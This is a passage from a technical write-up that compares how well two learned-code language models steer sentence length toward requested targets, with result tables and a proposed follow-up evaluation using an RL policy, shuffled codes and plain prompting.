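| Encyclopedia entry | 20 | 18, 20, 25 | 11, 19, 27 |
| Complaint letter | 19 | 21, 19, 17 | 12, 21, 28 |
| Recipe | 12 | 12, 13, 12 | 9, 16, 22 |
| Bedtime story | 18 | 16, 19, 21 | 11, 20, 29 |

The word model came within 3 words of the target in 4 of 12 cases, but the unsteered text already met those four targets. The model met none of the eight targets that required a change. The last column below shows a model that writes 20-word sentences regardless of the request.

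| Measure | Word model | Rhythm model | Always 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss with hindsight actions (nats) | 0.30 | 1.60 | not applicable |
| Targets reached that required a change | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Average error (words) | 6.8 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Average gain | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Gain in individual contexts | −0.20 to 0.35 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0 |
| Change in formality between the 10-word and 30-word requests | +0.01 | +0.12 | not applicable |
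| Change in mathematics score (points) | −0.1 | −1.2 | not applicable |

The word model is far better by the CoLA paper's measure, because its codes remove 1.5 nats of uncertainty per token. But its average error is no lower than that of a model that ignores the request, and in the complaint letter, asking for longer sentences made them shorter.

The rhythm model's codes remove only 0.2 nats, about as much as they could if they determined only where sentences end. If each token had a 1 in 20 chance of ending the sentence, the entropy of whether it does would be 0.2 nats. The model still can't stretch recipes to 30 words, and its longer sentences are also more formal, a side effect like the one Chang and colleagues found. The word model has very few side effects, but only because it hardly responds.

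Now suppose the tester replaces the fixed rule with an RL-trained policy that receives the target, and the word model reaches 6 of the 8 targets. Its codes could produce those six lengths after all, but only an optimiser could find the right ones. If a random codebook with the same kind of policy also reaches 6, learning the codes did not help with this task.

For the rhythm model, the tester would shuffle the codes and refit the fixed rule. If the rule then reached none of the targets instead of 6, this would confirm that it relied on the codes having stable meanings. The tester would next compare the codes with prompting. If a plain request for 30-word sentences reaches 7 of the 8 targets with less effect on formality, the rhythm model is still controllable, but a developer would have little reason to use its codes for sentence length.
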